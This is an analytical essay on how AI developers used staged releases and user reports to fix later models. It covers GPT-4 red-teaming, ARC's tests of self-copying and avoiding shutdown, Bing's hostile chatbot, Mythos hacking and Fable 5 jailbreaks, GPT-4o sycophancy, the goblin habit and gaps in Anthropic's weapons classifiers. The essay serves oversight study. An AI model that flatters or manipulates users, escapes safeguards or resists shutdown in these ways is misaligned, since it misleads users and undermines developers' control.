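The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the private stage. The outside experts tried to provoke dangerous answers in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity, and OpenAI used what they found to train the model further. For instance, after the experts got GPT-4 to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected extra training data to teach it to refuse such requests. This finding changed the training of GPT-4 itself before its release, rather than the training of its successor.

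One of the outside groups, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at this. But the group had access only to early versions, which it could not fine-tune for the task, and OpenAI acknowledged that the released version had improved in ways relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses.

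OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the risk. OpenAI reported this advice but released GPT-4 in March anyway. It had published no standard that GPT-4 had to meet before release, and it would not publish its first Preparedness Framework for another nine months. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to end the private stage of testing and fixing the model.

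Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had meanwhile put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. The Bing chatbot's replies were polite in short exchanges but could become hostile or emotional in long ones. In mid-February the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to use a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February the company limited users to five questions per session, then loosened the limit within days. Microsoft did not confirm until 14 March that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4.

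This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. Ten days of public use exposed a fault that six months of expert testing had not prevented, and the fault did little lasting damage. The episode is weaker evidence that the companies learned from one stage before starting the next. Microsoft's fix was to limit the length of conversations, which left the model unchanged. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four weeks later. The GPT-4 technical report thanks the Bing team for helping with safe deployment but does not trace any particular change to what Bing's users found.

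Microsoft may have failed to act on an earlier warning. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. Roose reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests involved GPT-4, then confirmed that some had used an early version of it. It is unclear whether the chatbot in the complaint used that version. If it did, Microsoft had more than two months' notice of the problem before the February launch.

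A week after GPT-4 came out, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful. Altman thought the letter lacked technical detail, but said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. The delay gave OpenAI a chance to learn from GPT-4 before starting on its successor, but Altman did not present it as a response to anything the company had found, so it is weak evidence of a safety decision.

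### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of how well it could hack. During testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model called this a striking leap over earlier models. Attackers could do a great deal of harm with the model, but defenders could use it to find flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, set out a plan to give defenders a head start.

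| From | Who had access | How long | What Anthropic and its partners measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic staff | 6 weeks | Hacking ability and unwanted behaviour |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | 8 weeks | Flaws found, confirmed and fixed |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | 1 week | The same |
| 9 June | Everyone, to Fable 5; Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 | 3 days | How well the safeguards held |

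Many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April, so outsiders had the model before the public knew how Anthropic assessed its risks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed a deadline in its own Responsible Scaling Policy for publishing such an assessment.

Anthropic also stated that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. It had concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy covers, such as help with biological weapons, remained low. A critic could conclude that Anthropic's safety framework missed the danger that most worried the company. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic did more than its rules required. Both can be true, but a company that withholds a model voluntarily can release it whenever it likes.

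The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), they and Anthropic found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated.

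Fixing the flaws was much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. The security researcher Patrick Garrity said that under 1% of the discovered flaws had been fixed by September. The delay gave defenders a useful but short head start. Only 63 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, while the software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw.

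Some security researchers doubted that the delay was necessary. The security company AISLE showed eight openly available models the code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, and all eight recognised the flaw. But finding the right code to examine is much of the work, and Mozilla's results are hard to explain as marketing.

Keeping the model within the group also proved difficult. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised people had begun using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) had warned about leaks during staged releases, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered access to it online. Unlike Stability AI, Anthropic could cut off the unauthorised users' access.

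### What changed before Fable 5

Anthropic had said it would offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. The Glasswing partners' eight weeks with the model measured how useful it was to defenders. Their use could not show whether Anthropic had safeguards this strong, because they were using the model for the cybersecurity work that the safeguards would have to block.

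In April, Anthropic said it would instead launch the safeguards first with a new version of Claude Opus, a weaker model whose failures would do less harm, and improve them there. It seems to have done so. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, but by late May, after the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic was exempting approved security professionals from such restrictions. This is the clearest use of iterative deployment in the Mythos case.

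Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released together on 9 June, are the same new model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems) check for use in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. If a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably get answers only to harmless requests. Even so, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus.

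Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. It also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. It began keeping all customers' data from both models for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

Before the launch, outsiders tried to jailbreak Fable 5 by using specially worded prompts to get round its safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of dangerous abilities. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them.

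Outsiders could not tell how firm the condition was, because Anthropic had not said publicly which test results would be good enough. They could not tell, for example, whether the UK institute's progress counted as a pass or a failure. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had developed strong enough safeguards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, still listed them as something Anthropic had "yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic declared them robust enough for everyone. It can hardly have built them in that week, since it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch, and testers had been attacking them for weeks. Most likely, the work was nearly finished and Anthropic was waiting for the last results.

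Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to releasing a public version in under three months. In its defence, Anthropic says it meant the restrictions to last only until the safeguards were ready, and that it chose to block too much rather than wait until it could block precisely. Some users disliked that choice, and others objected to hidden limits on the model. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company withdrew the hidden limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

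Mythos Preview therefore changed how Anthropic released its successor and what safeguards it used. There is no similar sign that it changed how Anthropic trained the successor, since Mythos 5 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model at the time. Training may have changed one model later. Anthropic intentionally left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, according to the news report *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5's classifiers also redirect fewer requests to an older model than Fable 5's do. Concern about what Mythos could do is the obvious explanation, but a model with weaker hacking skills is also easier to sell without restrictions that annoy users.

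### The US government's limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, even those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order.

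Amazon researchers prompted the directive by reporting a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company thought that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

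Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for others to check.

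The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The episode also gives a rare measurement of response time. Under heavy pressure, but without having to retrain the model, Anthropic took 18 days to investigate a finding, build a new safeguard, have the government test it and get permission to relaunch.

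OpenAI first offered its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a limited preview at the government's request, then released it generally on 9 July. Restricting a model before general release is much less disruptive than recalling it afterwards. OpenAI later also limited who could use the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. But a government request to wait only delays a release unless someone specifies what would end the wait.

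*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested taking that decision partly away from companies by having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model. Otherwise, outside testers might fear losing their access if they reported something embarrassing. That worry applies to the Glasswing partners, because Anthropic chose them itself and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Even so, Amazon, whose cloud business was one of those partners, produced the report that led to Fable 5 being taken offline.

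Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak. A developer could also use them to state in advance which score would stop a launch.

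## Flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5: faults noticed in use

Staged releases suit dangers that a company is already looking for. OpenAI was not looking for the flattery that users noticed in GPT-4o in April 2025, or for the habit of mentioning goblins that grew between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Both faults began with training that rewarded answers people would enjoy. OpenAI has explained both in unusual detail, so outsiders can trace each one from the first complaints to the training of later models.

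### How the flattering update got through

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept retraining it under the same name. Over the next year, it released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, focused on personality and helpfulness. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user posing as someone with an eating disorder.

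During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several criteria, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each score shapes what the model learns to favour. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

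This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan. On the main score, an honest answer gets 8 out of 10 and a flattering one gets 6, but users rate the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main score counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5.

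Before release, OpenAI's fixed tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. A small group of ChatGPT users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

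Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. The company had to weigh their impressions against good test scores and happy users, and it launched the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These measured whether users were pleased, which is what OpenAI had trained the model to achieve. The expert testers judged by a different standard, so their vague unease was better evidence than it seemed.

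OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday, complaints and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days from the start of the rollout, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could act this fast because it had an older version ready and ran the model on its own computers.

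### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to steer its training away from sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of several default personalities. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found this post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, published on 2 May, which he considered much more thorough.

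In the second post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an early "alpha" stage for volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

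OpenAI kept the promise about training. GPT-5 came out 104 days after the April update, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the new models to be less sycophantic. The company had them respond to conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, scored each response for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. It noted that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model less than further training does.

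| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5's fast model | 0.052 | −64% |
| GPT-5's reasoning model | 0.040 | −72% |

In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. That GPT-4o was a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. So even the version the company considered acceptable still flattered users a good deal, and the scandal led OpenAI to work on the general tendency as well as the one bad update.

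This is among the clearest cases of a fault in one model changing the training of the next, because OpenAI described the fault, the method and the result. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the figures are OpenAI's own and a model trained to lower its sycophancy score may learn partly to get lower scores without flattering less. The reasoning model succeeded o3 rather than GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for o3, so the 72% does not show how much that line of models improved.

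In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz accepted that less blatant flattery was a large improvement in the short term, but worried that training against flattery that people notice would teach models to flatter without being noticed, which he thought more dangerous. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a related test of whether a second AI system could tell, from a model's written reasoning, that a user's opinion had influenced the answer. On some moral questions, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the influence less often than GPT-5.5 did, which made it harder to detect. On medical questions where the patient had proposed a diagnosis, it acknowledged the influence more often. These results do not show how often a model gives in to the user's opinion.

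It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept testing for sycophancy before releases. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), all published after GPT-5's release, contain no sycophancy score, and the GPT-5.6 card has no section on the subject. OpenAI may still measure it privately, but outsiders can't check.

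OpenAI added public tests for two dangers related to flattery: mishandling signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* describes how OpenAI developed these tests alongside an October 2025 update to GPT-5, on which it consulted more than 170 mental health experts. Both tests became part of its standard checks before release. They cover some of the worst consequences of an agreeable chatbot, but a model could pass both and still praise users' business plans regardless of quality.

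In March 2026 OpenAI made the tests harder by having simulated users pressure a model over long conversations. The scores below are the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% |
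| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% |

These conversations are deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary use are much lower. But the drop at GPT-5.5 is large. On the mental health test, the share of messages that broke the policies rose from 1.5% to 18% in one generation, then fell below 1% in the next. A new model can lose an improvement that its predecessor had, so a company has to check each new model for the same fault.

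A worse score also doesn't necessarily block a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse on both dangers than the October version of GPT-5 (but better than the August version). *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives a starker example. On a similar test about self-harm, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the policies in 90.1% of its messages, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI reported no increase in bad responses during trials with real users, and released the model.

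In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to settle this kind of conflict the other way. Its decision is more defensible than the one about GPT-4o, because the trials checked for harmful answers as well as user satisfaction. The new model also still did better on the test than the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant, at 83.9%. But a small trial can easily miss very rare harms. OpenAI acknowledged that the two kinds of evidence disagreed and said it would investigate after the launch.

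### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Reducing flattery also had a commercial cost. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model felt cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and said its own tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

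Some of these users weren't asking for flattery. They had got used to a particular writing style, or had built their work around one model and disliked losing it overnight. But a company that wants to keep its subscribers has a reason to make a model agreeable, and the most attached users are the most likely to complain when it becomes less agreeable. OpenAI's safety staff have to resist this pressure at every release, whereas the scandal over the April update created pressure against flattery only once.

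GPT-5.1 Instant, released that November, was more conversational than the model before it. Users now complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and their complaints led OpenAI to discover the goblins.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

In response to complaints about GPT-5.1, OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit may have begun earlier. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and an occasional "little goblin" in a metaphor could be charming.

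The goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. Most of them came from "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm about science and philosophy. OpenAI had promised this kind of choice after the flattery episode. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the other personalities combined.

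PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in the "Nerdy" personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, by 737% in "Quirky" and by 265% in "Friendly". They rose by 64% in the default personality and fell only in "Efficient" and "Professional". A general fashion for goblins on the internet would probably have produced a more even increase across personalities.

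The Nerdy prompt could explain some of the goblins, but not those that appeared without it. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to search the answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared how each reward signal had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it had scored other answers to the same tasks. The signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

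OpenAI's explanation of what happened next has four steps:

1. The company rewarded the model for a playful style when the Nerdy personality was switched on. Some of the winning answers contained goblins, so the model learned to produce more of them.
2. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts one shared network, and nothing guarantees that a change stays in the situation where the model earned the reward.
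3. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The goblins went in with them.
4. The model picked up the habit from these examples too and produced still more goblins, some of which could enter the next set of examples.

The third step matters most for later models, because a company can remove a bad reward and still pass the behaviour on through old answers in its training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

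OpenAI's best evidence for the spread is that, during training, goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This fits the explanation well but does not quite prove it. The cleanest test would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward and count its goblin mentions, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

### Five releases with the same fault

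OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI could only add an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction, which appeared twice, was never to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Days before OpenAI explained the reason for the instruction, the public learned of it from a file the company had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

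Such an instruction leaves the trained habit in place. *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (TidBITS, 2026) reports that in May, after OpenAI's explanation came out, ChatGPT was still producing phrases such as "the filesystem goblin" while the writer was preparing a presentation.

| Flagship | Goblin mentions | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Up 175% after launch | Measured the habit but was not alarmed |
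| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | No separate figure | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No separate figure | |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Up 64% on GPT-5.2 in the default personality | Found the cause, retired Nerdy, changed training |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Up again on GPT-5.4, even without Nerdy | Added an instruction in Codex |

The fault therefore persisted through five flagship releases in 162 days, including GPT-5.1. The count falls to four without GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 mainly with GPT-5.2 because it made no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Published figures show an increase for only three of the five models, though OpenAI describes the habit as growing across generations. GPT-5.6, the next flagship, came out 239 days after GPT-5.1 and was the first that OpenAI could have trained from the start knowing the cause.

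Most of the delay came before anyone looked for a cause. OpenAI measured the habit soon after GPT-5.1 launched, but investigated it seriously only after the launch of GPT-5.4, which came 113 days after GPT-5.1's. It then found the cause quickly enough to start making changes within weeks. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, as we would expect when flagships come out about every 56 days. OpenAI could have held GPT-5.5 back and retrained it, but the goblins were far too minor a fault to justify that.

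A dangerous fault might not have lasted as long as the goblins did, because OpenAI would have had strong reason to investigate it in November and delay the next release. It withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days of noticing the problem. How long the goblins lasted is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the company responds to faults it considers serious.

The goblins are a better guide to what happens when a fault does not look serious, or when nobody sees it. They were very easy to detect, because anyone could recognise one and OpenAI could count them by searching for a word. Suppose a reward had instead taught the model to sound slightly more certain than its evidence justified, or to leave out awkward facts a little more often. No single answer would have looked strange, and OpenAI could not have found the bad examples in the training data by searching for particular words. The habit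 could still have passed from one model to the next through the same four steps.

OpenAI had already learned from the flattery episode that an extra reward could change a model's behaviour in ways the company's tests missed. It then trained GPT-5 against flattery, but did not discover what the Nerdy reward was favouring until several models later. This suggests that OpenAI had learned more about flattery than about the kind of mistake that caused it.

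OpenAI says the goblin investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing behaviour and tracing problems to their source. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to preview how a new model will behave in real conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a large sample of past ChatGPT conversations, then searched the results for misbehaviour. It found no new kinds, and no sign of "calculator hacking", an unwanted behaviour that first emerged in GPT-5.1 Thinking. This kind of preview could catch a fault like the goblins before release if someone recognises the odd behaviour as a fault.

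## Anthropic's danger thresholds, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the August 2026 risk report

OpenAI was not testing for flattery or goblins when they reached users. Anthropic has tested its flagship models for two far more serious dangers, and its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for each. The dangers are help with making chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research, in which models do so much of a developer's work that progress speeds up sharply. Its weapons findings on one model led Anthropic to protect the next one better, though it later found a gap in that protection. Most of its tests for automated AI research stopped being informative, and it has since rewritten that threshold and withdrawn its promise to pause.

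### The warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). It said in May 2025 that all its models until then had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model, and sophisticated attackers other than governments. A model needs ASL-3 once it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education obtain and use such a weapon.

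Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, was well below that level. But it had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that there was a substantial probability the next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later reported that after this launch it decided to put those safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

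That model, Claude Opus 4, came out 87 days later. In one of Anthropic's pre-release tests, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the unaided score. A good written plan is still far from a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But it could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model, so it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

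Anthropic's practical reason for moving early was to develop and refine the safeguards before it depended on them. The company was also right not to wait for proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, because it would have released the model with the weaker safeguards while it continued testing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its rewritten policy, describes what ASL-3 involves. Classifiers check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic vets customers who ask for exemptions, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and guards the model's weights against theft. It expects that someone building a weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so the classifiers don't need to catch everything. If a classifier missed one dangerous request in ten, for example, a person who needed 30 answers would get about three.

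This is the clearest case so far of a finding about one model changing the safeguards on the next. Anthropic saw the warning sign, expected the next model to be more dangerous, and had its response ready at launch. It also kept the safeguards on later flagships, including Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The case provides much less evidence about training, since most of what Anthropic added is outside the model and doesn't change its abilities.

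### Eleven months without the classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not covered contractors hired through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers. Anthropic uses the results in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that no traffic from the platforms these contractors used went through the blocking classifiers from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Together they generated around 133 million exchanges.

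The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for dangerous answers at one of these vendors.

Monitoring missed the gap because traffic from the platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Anthropic's staff therefore saw no unusual pattern, and could reconstruct what had happened only from the raw transcripts.

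They did this by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from tests that tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or harmful purpose.

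Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is reasonable evidence, since Anthropic expects an attacker to need a lot of help, but it isn't conclusive. An attacker could spread the questions over many short conversations, and the average person on these platforms had about 2,700 exchanges. The search also depended on one model recognising dangerous biology in other models' conversations.

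The gap lasted through at least five flagship releases, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The fault lay in how Anthropic routed the traffic, so testing each new model more thoroughly would not have exposed it. Anthropic had overlooked the feedback platforms altogether in its February risk report. In August, it raised its estimate of the weapons risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

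There was already one on the same platforms. Following a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic responded impressively fast, containing the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. But someone outside the company had to report it, as users had done with the goblins.

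### The AI research tests run out

Testing whether a model can do research is harder than testing whether it can tutor someone in biology, because research is open-ended and takes a long time. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the first research threshold at the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The company used collections of programming and research tasks to check whether each new model had reached it.

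Models soon got nearly full marks on these tasks, so Anthropic could learn little from the scores beyond a minimum level of ability. One test with a higher ceiling measured how much each new model could speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a huge improvement, but on a narrow task that does not test whether a model can choose a research question or recognise a misleading result.

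By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It concluded that the model was far from automating research and that the risk was very low.

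METR reviewed this argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. It first objected to the survey's small sample of 16 people. If one researcher in ten thought the model could do the job, a random group of 16 would include none of them almost one time in five. METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions and the coarse answer options, and it found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

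People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial used much weaker models than Opus 4.6, so it is weak evidence of whether Opus 4.6 saved time, but it shows that confident self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

METR's larger objection was to the question Anthropic had asked. METR thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that a model could make all researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them. Progress could then become dangerously fast long before full automation.

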